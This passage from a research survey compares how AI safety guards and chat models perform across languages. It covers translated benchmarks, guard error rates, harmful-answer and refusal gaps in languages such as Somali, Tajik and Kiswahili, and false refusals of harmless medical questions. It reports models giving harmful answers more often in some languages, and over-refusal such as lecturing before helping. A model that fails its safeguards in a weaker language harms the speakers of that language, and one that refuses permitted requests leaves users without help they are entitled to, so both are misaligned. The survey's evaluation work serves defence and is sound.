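The number of languages a developer claims for a guard can be much larger than the number in its training data. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained on all 17 languages they claim to cover. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *CREST* rely much more on transfer from one language to another:

| Guard | Languages claimed | Languages with safety examples | Examples |
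|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | over 20 | 9 | 386,661 |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | 1.91 million |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 15 by translation, plus the originals | 1.19 million |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 30,000 in English, translated into 12 languages |

PolyGuard's languages include Arabic, Hindi and Thai but not Kiswahili, Hausa or Amharic. About 1.47 million of its training examples were machine-translated from an English dataset, and 0.43 million come from real conversations between people and chatbots. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, notes this heavy reliance on translation.

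Kumar and colleagues copied the English labels onto the translations, then checked 50 examples per language, with three annotators for each. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100. The majority labels for the translations and the English originals almost always matched, with an agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (0.46), so many of the labels were debatable even before translation. A sample of 50 can also miss occasional errors. If translation changed the label in 6% of a language's examples, a sample that size would contain no changed labels about one time in 20.

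Kumar and colleagues also trained guards on each kind of data separately. These are the results for the version built on the Qwen2.5 model:

| Training data | PolyGuard's translated test (F1) | Outside multilingual tests (F1) | Tests with unsafe text only (share caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated examples | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

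Training on real conversations worked as well as training on translated examples on the outside tests, with less than a third as much data, but it did 20 points worse on the translated test. That test comes from the same English source as the translated training examples, so their advantage there may come from familiar subjects as well as familiar phrasing. The last column is less informative because a guard can catch more unsafe text by flagging more text overall.

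Removing poor translations from the training data did not reliably improve the guard either, and the effects differed between the two models the team tried. The team suspects that poor translations help the Qwen2.5 version because the tests contain low-quality text. If so, a higher score on those tests may partly reflect skill at reading bad translations.

Qwen3Guard's list of 119 languages is much longer, but Chinese and English make up 49% of its examples. Another 11 named languages account for 47%, and the rest make up less than 5%, about 55,000 examples. Its developers, the Qwen team at Alibaba, checked translations with automatic tests, a model judge and some manual review. Since they translated into only 15 additional languages, most of the 119 presumably have no safety examples. For those languages, the guard depends on what its base model learned from general text.

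Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator decides how to treat the middle category. The largest version has these F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that people translated by hand:

| Treatment of "controversial" | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less-tested languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| As safe | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

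Treating "controversial" as safe lowers the score by 17 points in English, 45 in Arabic and 40 in the 30 other languages. An operator who relaxed this setting to reduce false positives would remove much more protection from Arabic speakers than from English speakers. The strict setting protects Arabic speakers better, but a test made of toxic prompts can't measure how many harmless messages that setting would block.

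### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

Lavish Bansal and Naman Mishra designed CREST to avoid translating training examples into every language. They started from XLM-R, a model that represents text in 100 languages as lists of numbers. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, averaged the numbers for each language and grouped the languages whose averages were close together. They then chose one or two languages from each of the eight groups for training. Hindi, for example, stands in for Sindhi and Assamese.

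CREST was trained on translated examples in 13 languages, including Kiswahili, which the Mombasa parent speaks. A Hausa speaker has to rely on transfer from those languages. Bansal and Mishra call all 13 high-resource, although Nicholas and Bhatia class Kiswahili as low-resource. The 11 test languages that Bansal and Mishra call "low-resource" include Thai, which has tens of millions of web documents, and several European languages such as Slovenian. Results for that group are therefore weaker evidence about the languages with the least data than the label implies.

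The larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the 11 unseen languages, with 83.9 in Hausa. All the non-English tests were machine-translated from English. ServiceNow's developers did the same in *AprielGuard* (2025), translating English benchmarks into eight widely used languages. They also list HarmBench, one of CREST's six tests, among the benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on it.

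Another of the six, JBB-Behaviors, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. A guard that flagged all 200 would get an F1 score of 67. The larger CREST model scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai. If Bansal and Mishra used both halves of the collection, their guard did little better in Thai than one that flagged every request.

A guard trained on Hindi worked about as well on Assamese and Sindhi tests as guards trained on examples translated into those languages. On Assamese tests, the Hindi guard scored 83.9 and the Assamese guard 84.7. On Sindhi tests, the Hindi guard scored 86.1 and the Sindhi guard 85.6. A closely related language may be a good substitute, or the Assamese and Sindhi translations may have been too poor to add much. Because the tests were also translated, the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

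CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected test of culturally specific harms. The larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4, while PolyGuard scored 75.7. Bansal and Mishra cite this result to illustrate the limits of translated data. But the test also differs from the others in subject, so unfamiliar kinds of harm could account for part of the drop.

### Five systems on cases from native speakers

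*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Gabriel Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston (October 2026), uses HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck instead of translated tests. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the cases in these two public collections, which cover English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French, Polish, Arabic and Hindi. The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

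The researchers ran five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and the seven-billion-parameter PolyGuard. The keyword list also involved translation, since its makers built it semi-automatically from an Italian source. For Qwen3Guard, the researchers counted only "unsafe" as a flag.

The harmless cases resemble hate speech. They include people quoting an insult in order to condemn it, swearing for emphasis and simply naming a minority. The harmful cases express hatred without slurs or profanity. A system can therefore do well only if it recognises what a sentence is doing, because the vocabulary often points the wrong way. These are the error rates in three languages:

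| System | English: harmless flagged / hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged / hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged / hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
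| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so ordinary messages would produce far fewer false positives. The false positive rates are useful for comparing systems and languages, but they don't predict how often a service would block its users.

In nine languages, the larger guards were much better at separating hateful from harmless cases, with the average AUC rising from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard (0.5 is guessing). In Arabic, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it was 0.54 for all three guards. If an operator replaced the small Qwen3Guard with the large one, English speakers would get fewer false positives and less missed hate. Arabic speakers would also get fewer false positives, but the share of hate missed would rise from 50% to 63%.

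Native speakers could usually judge the cases correctly. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases they labelled correctly. Annotators scored 0.99 in English, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the annotators, by 6 to 55 points.

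Three of the four exceptions were the guards' results in French, where annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful and reached only 0.70. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. English sets an unusually high standard because the English collection kept only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label, but 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages still fell short.

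Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than German, French or Spanish, and PolyGuard trained on Arabic too, so a simple shortage of examples doesn't explain the Arabic result. Script is a plausible cause of the Hindi result. Machine translators normally write Hindi in Devanagari, so translated examples would give a guard little training on the romanised form. But Sabadin and colleagues did not compare the two scripts, or compare guards trained on translated data with guards trained on native-written data. Their test shows that these guards fail some speakers, but not how much of the failure comes from translation.

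Detecting hate speech is also outside the guards' intended task, which is to judge requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. PolyGuard, for example, received each case as a user's request with an empty answer. The cases follow templates and may overlap with the systems' training data, because HateCheck has been public since 2021. The authors think their results probably understate the disparities, because none of the languages tested is low-resource by their standard.

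All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and their results for each case. Their commercial interest matters most for their wider proposal that safety systems should judge messages by what they do instead of the words they use. They did not test whether such a system would work more equally across languages.

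### When few false positives mean little protection

The keyword list flags no harmless cases in romanised Hindi, but it also misses all the hate, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and never match Latin letters. The three guards flag fewer harmless cases and miss more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language. An auditor who ranked languages only by false positives would conclude that Hindi speakers are treated most fairly, even though these systems protect them least.

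Counting only misses can lead to the opposite mistake of overrating a classifier that flags too many harmless cases. The toxicity classifier misses only 18.6% of hate in romanised Hindi, its joint lowest miss rate, but it also flags 57.7% of the harmless cases. Its AUC there is 0.64, so much of its high catch rate comes from flagging nearly everything that looks suspicious. Counting "controversial" as unsafe has a similar effect on the small Qwen3Guard, which then flags 68% of harmless cases in Hindi and between 78% and 85% in the other ten languages.

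The toxicity classifier's scores differ between languages mainly in where they fall relative to the threshold. Its typical score for a harmless case is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it misses 54% of French hate and 25% of Portuguese hate. It also flags 42% of harmless French cases and 58% of harmless Portuguese ones. Separate thresholds could make these rates more equal, but the classifier would still be poor in both languages, with an AUC of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

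### How large a gap chance can produce

Comparing the best and worst languages can also mislead because measured error rates vary by chance. Suppose a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 cases per language. Each measured rate will typically be about three points away from 10%. With ten languages, one will usually be well above 10% and another well below it. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this situation and found an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst measured rates.

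The expected gap shrinks slowly as the test grows and widens with each language added:

| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a common way of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with a true gap of ten points, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend shuffling the results between languages many times. The average gap after shuffling is the gap to expect if language had no effect, and the auditor can compare the observed gap with it.

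This comparison supports the finding on missed hate. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap between English and romanised Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected from shuffling. Without Hindi, the gap was still 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected. The expected gaps are large because each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, and a guard that fails on one case tends to fail on every case made from the same template.

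The differences in false positives are much less certain. PolyGuard's best and worst languages were 12.3 points apart, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. Sabadin and colleagues say that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them poorly. The evidence for poor protection is good, since the gap in missed hate is larger than chance would produce, even with Hindi excluded. But Arabic could have the highest false positive rate only because of which templates happened to be used.

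An auditor needs about 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that language's error rate is 15%, the auditor needs about 800 cases per language. The auditor needs this many harmless cases to compare false positives and the same number of harmful cases to compare misses.

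## Differences in protection between languages, and tests that are themselves translated

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, with or without a separate guard model. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that this protection was weaker in low-resource languages. In one study, which Mustafa and Wu cite, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. A difference in how well a system prevents harm in two languages is called a cross-lingual safety gap. Many of the tests use English prompts translated into other languages, so a measured gap may come from the model, the translation, or whoever judged the answers.

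### Separating a hard language from a hard prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University tried to tell these sources apart in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They mainly used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that its makers had translated into Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial chat models from five companies in 61 configurations, each pairing one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered all 3,150 versions of the prompts ten times, and GPT-5.2 judged which of the 1.9 million answers were safe.

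The analysis uses item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the student is a chat model and the right answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety, and δ, how much better or worse that model does in this language;
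- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English;
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt;
- τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language;
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The model then answers safely 88% of the time in English. If Kiswahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the figure falls to 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 2 in Kiswahili, it falls to 38%. Exam boards look for the same kind of gap when they check whether a question is unfair to one of two equally able groups of students.

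Dividing the difficulty between γ and τ requires some prompts that are about equally hard in every language. The researchers picked 40 with a statistical test and call their method a heuristic. The results also depend on the choice of English as the reference language. When the researchers used other languages, two lists of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps shared, on average, only 38% of their combined entries. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but low enough to make any single entry uncertain.

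### Models that were least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave harmful answers more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations (xAI), all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations (Anthropic). Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 cases are not independent. With one configuration per model, the same was true of six of the 16 models.

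Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts, 15.4% of Javanese ones, 14.7% of Kiswahili ones and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The GPT models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Kiswahili or Javanese. The evidence from DeepSeek is weaker than that from Grok because only about 3% of DeepSeek's answers were harmful overall, so different results on a few prompts could change which language did worst.

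A repeat with a second translated test, XSafety, again found the reversal, in 22 of 53 configurations. Eight GPT configurations showed it on XSafety but not on MultiJail, and for eight Grok configurations it was the other way round. The reversal is therefore not specific to MultiJail, but whether a given model shows it depends partly on the test.

A model can look safe in Javanese because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in about 4% of its Javanese answers and fewer in Kiswahili and Bengali. Removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least six points worse.

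In Grok's eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of harmful answers was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Bengali speakers don't gain much from being better protected than English speakers, because every GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini configuration had a rate below 12% across all ten languages combined. A Bengali speaker would probably have been safer with one of those, even if it protected English speakers better than Bengali speakers.

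In low-resource languages, the models also more often refused a prompt on some of the ten attempts and answered it on others. A test that uses each prompt only once will therefore be less reliable for Javanese than for English.

### How much bad translation explains

The Stanford team scored the translated prompts with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller prompt-specific gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 prompts, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the gaps (correlation −0.01).

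Severe mistranslations, however, were overrepresented among the largest gaps. The native speakers judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible, and six of these were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car up. The car prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. In another Bengali prompt, illegal drugs became medicine, the same confusion that *dawa* invites in Kiswahili. A model that answers the softened question looks less safe in Bengali, although it never received the original request.

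The 1% figure may understate the role of translation in MultiJail. The automatic quality scores agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, and noise in the scores lowers any correlation with them. Nobody rated the Kiswahili or Javanese prompts, although those languages had the most prompts with a substantial extra gap (34% and 44%, compared with 17% to 27% in the others). However, the correlation was even closer to zero on XSafety, which was translated with Google Translate, so ordinary differences in translation quality probably explain little of why a chat model refuses one prompt and answers another. This conclusion does not extend to a translate-first pipeline, because its classifier receives only the translation.

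Much of the remaining variation is unexplained. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons, more than abstract ones, such as discrimination. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or the US Social Security number, which a model may associate less strongly with danger in Bengali than in English.

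### Somali: far fewer refusals, few more harmful answers

Small models that anyone can download give a much bleaker picture. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, put 100 harmful prompts to four of them in English and in Somali, a language with 15 to 20 million native speakers. Claude Sonnet sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, which were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Dahir, who speaks Somali natively, labelled 34 answers that Claude declined to classify. The counts per 100 prompts were:

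| Model | English: refused / harmful / unclear | Somali: refused / harmful / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 / 4 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 / 17 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 |

Refusals fell by between 40 and 93 percentage points from English to Somali, while harmful answers rose only from 21 of 400 to 30 of 400. Only nine of those 30 were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Aya refused far less in Somali but also gave fewer harmful answers, because it produced almost nothing intelligible.

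Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Aya and Llama to 2% and Qwen to none. Three of the four models were therefore close to useless in Somali, which limits the harm they can help someone do. But a Somali speaker who needed a warning or a referral to a doctor would probably not get one.

Some of the gap may come from the set-up. Every conversation began with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, which may influence a model less when the question is in Somali. Three of the models ran in a compressed form, which may degrade their Somali more than their English. Dahir alone checked the translations and the automatic labels, and describes the perfect agreement on 74 answers as a consistency check rather than independent validation.

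### Five languages of India and a misleading average

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms*, found a gap that varies even among neighbouring languages. They translated 280 English prompts with NLLB, had students fluent in each language correct the output, and tested three open models. The last column follows from the other two:

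| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The models gave harmful answers about as often in Hindi as in English, but more than four times as often in Gujarati and Kannada. Shukla and colleagues attribute the increase to greater distance from English. But Gujarati is closely related to Hindi, so distance from English can't explain the difference between those two.

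The averages also depend heavily on one model, Llama 3 8B. It gave harmful answers to more than 45% of the prompts in Gujarati and Kannada, which accounts for at least 15 of the roughly 22 percentage points in each average. A Gujarati speaker's risk therefore varied greatly with which model the service used.

The "neither" group is just as large in English as in Gujarati, so its size is no evidence of a difference between languages, though the paper treats it as a sign that safety breaks down outside English. In one example from the paper, a model answered a Kannada request for help with fraud with a few remarks about the state of Karnataka and its silk. The paper's claim that refusals fall by more than half in Indian languages is also weak, because it relies on an English rate of 82.7% that other researchers measured on other models. The paper's own three models refused only 39.3% of the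 English prompts.

### Whether one refusal mechanism serves every language

English safety training would protect speakers of every language if models used the same internal mechanism to refuse in all of them. A model represents each text as a list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, called the refusal direction, is associated with refusal. A 2025 study of 14 languages concluded that this direction is nearly universal. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, objects that only one of the 14, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, and that it fitted the pattern badly.

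Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B. It failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal signal inside the model, the failure rate fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the languages partly share a refusal mechanism, but those with the weakest protection share it least.

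The model also separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in those two languages. On a measure where 1 means clean separation and values near 0 mean overlap, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. Strengthening the signal there would probably make the model refuse more harmless requests too, as lowering the threshold does after a noisy translation step.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. They prepared two versions of their English prompts in each language. The literal version was a Google translation that native speakers had corrected. For the localised version, native speakers rewrote the prompt as people in their community might put it, keeping the same harmful intent.

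The researchers then calculated how much of the English signal reappeared in each language. Across three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the share was between −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and 27% in the other, Kiswahili in Llama. A negative share means that harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from refusal.

Localising the prompts made little difference. The shares for the two versions were never much more than three points apart, and localising raised the share in some languages and lowered it in others. At least for this measure, a corrected literal translation would have led to the same conclusion as the more expensive localisation.

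The weak refusal signal doesn't fully establish why the models fail. Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal, and cite a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Kiswahili. But native speakers also saw models repeat prompts, switch languages and produce corrupted Amharic script, and a model that can't understand a prompt won't show a refusal signal either. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that larger models may behave differently.

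### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define failure differently. The Stanford team counted harmful answers. Dahir's headline figure measures missing refusals, and Ivanova counted every response other than a refusal as compliance. If the Tajik answers were often gibberish, as the Somali ones were, the 92% figure would greatly overstate the danger. By Ivanova's definition, Llama would have complied with 93% of the Somali prompts, although it gave harmful answers to 12%.

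*TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, therefore recommends reporting harmful and off-target answers together. Neither rate alone correlated with the amount of data available for a language, but their sum was higher in languages with less data. Kiswahili had the strongest explicit refusals and was also the exception in Llama, which suggests that it is one of the better-served African languages. The Stanford study's low-resource languages were Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese, so its reassuring results may not extend to Somali or Twi.

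The studies also tested different models. The Stanford study covered only commercial models, while the studies with the largest gaps mostly used small open ones. GPT-4o mini appears in both groups. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), it refused 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. When Zhang and colleagues tested it in ten languages, it gave harmful answers to at most 6.6% of prompts in any setting. Both results can be true because the ten languages did not include Yoruba, and a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and remained safe in both, so protection isn't always weak in low-resource languages.

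The automated judges could account for some of the rest. Ivanova relied on WildGuard, a guard model built for English. In a test that Mustafa and Wu cite, WildGuard's F1 score for detecting harmful content was 79 on Singlish and 2 on Tamil. The Stanford judge agreed with two human evaluators on at least 93% of 300 answers, and perfectly in Kiswahili, but the Kiswahili check covered only 30 answers, which the evaluators read through Google Translate. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides stronger support for automated judges. People checked 450 items in each language and agreed with the judge on 92% to 95% in Amharic and 94% to 96% in Kiswahili.

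Together, the studies support the older finding that small open models protect users less in languages the models barely handle, though this often means that their answers are incoherent. Among commercial models, the gap depends on the company and is sometimes reversed. No study has yet run the same test on the same commercial and open models in Somali, Tajik and Kiswahili, with people reading the answers.

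### Ten languages in the joint exercise

People read the answers in the joint exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with its foreign partners. Vij and colleagues describe more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, alongside the English originals. The tests took place around February 2025 and used two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are labelled only Model A and Model B in the results.

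Annotators rated an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Results in the other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. This gap seems much smaller than those in the Somali and Tajik figures, and these models are two to four times as large as most of those in the Somali test.

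Results also vary by kind of harm, which the averages do not show. On jailbreaks, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category, more than the typical gap between English and any other language. The operator's choice of model could therefore affect a Kiswahili speaker's protection more than the language does.

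Responses rated acceptable could still be less helpful. Asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea firmly in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi. In French, a model passed one test because it had misunderstood the instruction. A safe answer in English is also little use to someone who can't read English, yet in Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin.

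### Where the automated judge disagreed with people

An automated judge had rated the same answers, so the institutes could compare its labels with those of their annotators:

| Language | Share of labels on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

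The judge did worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili, even though far more text exists in Japanese, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Because most languages had few annotators, some of the variation may reflect how strictly each group applied the guidelines.

The most common disagreement involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice, which the judge often marked acceptable but people did not. The Japanese institute published counts for 400 answers from each model. People found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, of which the judge flagged 41, and 30 from the other, of which it flagged 11. The judge flagged no answers that people accepted. A test that relied on the judge would have reported about half or less of the unacceptable answers that Japanese readers found.

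The judge made different errors in other languages. In Farsi, it usually recognised a refusal only at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. In Kiswahili, it classified an answer that opened with *Samahani, siwezi...* ("Sorry, I can't...") as not a refusal. The Kenyan annotators also found answers that it wrongly classified as refusals, and over the whole set it counted many more refusals in Kiswahili than they did. Refusal rates from such a judge may reflect manners and word order as much as safety.

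### What a translated test leaves out

A faithful translation can still make a poor test. The Cantonese annotator in the joint exercise judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem had expired, so a prompt about copying it no longer described an offence. The Farsi prompts were formal, although many people would write to a chatbot informally. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian test in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages.

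*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated prompts also carry over English ideas about which harms to look for. It instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. Translated text may also be milder. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a test in 12 languages, cites earlier evidence that models produce much less toxic output in response to translated text than to text people wrote in the language. As with X-Guard's test set, translation can therefore make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

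Careful work can remove many translation errors. Mustafa and Wu report that in LinguaSafe, combining machine translation with rewriting by a language model and correction by people cut the share of prompts with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. However, the categories of harm still came from Western sources.

Of the 37 collections that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only eight consist entirely of text originally written in the language being tested, and 25 mix native, translated or machine-generated text. Seven of the 27 safety tests concentrate on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten tests of general ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, adds that most safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages and that developers rarely do safety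 training in languages other than English.

Mustafa and Wu also scored each collection from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety tests averaged 1.44 for reporting results by language but only 0.44 for covering dialects and code-switching, and 18 of the 27 did not account for either. The scores involve a good deal of judgment. When the second author rescored 12 of the collections, only 51% of the scores matched exactly, although 92% were within one point. They revised some scores and definitions afterwards.

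A test's design can matter more than its language. Mustafa and Wu note that ChatGPT failed 53% of the prompts in a Chinese test designed around Chinese values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% in two simpler Chinese tests. The first test was also deliberately harder, so culture alone may not explain the difference. They also cite a hate-speech competition in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo annotators had agreed with one another much more often, and the Bodo examples were easier.

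Tests written by native speakers aren't necessarily representative. About two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic collection came from Egypt, so it may miss how people in Morocco or Iraq express the same threats. Good test results also don't establish how a system treats its users. Of the 27 safety tests, only S-Eval reports validation in a live service.

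## Refusals of harmless requests in different languages

Some chat models refuse harmless requests more often in low-resource languages than in English, but the measured differences are small, and several leading models of 2026 refuse almost no such requests in any language tested. The most direct evidence comes from *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declined 2.0% of the test's open-ended questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Kiswahili and none in English. The other main sources of refusal rates cover languages such as French, Arabic and Korean, so they provide only indirect evidence about Kiswahili or Zulu.

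### What counts as a refusal

To measure false refusals, researchers give a model harmless requests and count how many it refuses. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose. A model may answer every ordinary health question but refuse a harmless question on a sensitive topic, such as safety rules for explosives. It may also refuse harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as toning down a racist comment.

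The result also depends on how researchers sort the answers. Suppose the parent in Mombasa asks about mosquitoes again and gets one of these replies:

- *Samahani, siwezi kusaidia* ("Sorry, I can't help").
- Good advice about insecticides, after a lecture on the wrongness of killing.
- Advice about cough medicine for children.
- A jumble of Kiswahili and English that makes no sense.

A reply that only apologizes and declines to help is a refusal by any definition. *HealMed* counts only replies in which the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) would also count a reply that lectures the user before giving useful advice. Replies that misread the question or come out garbled are failures of understanding or fluency. A study that counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal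 would make a model that is bad at Kiswahili look overcautious in that language.

Even the strict definition can't always separate caution from confusion, because a model may give a stock apology when it doesn't understand a question. Automated judges can also miscount refusals, as the one in the joint exercise did in Kiswahili. Neither definition covers an answer that leaves out useful information without saying so, the loss that Yoon and colleagues described.

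### Medical questions in Kiswahili and Zulu

A team of 23 physicians and medical experts built *HealMed* over two years. Two experts checked each translated question against the English and corrected it where necessary. For four commercial models, the team counted explicit refusals among 400 answers in each language:

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
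| English, German, Spanish (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
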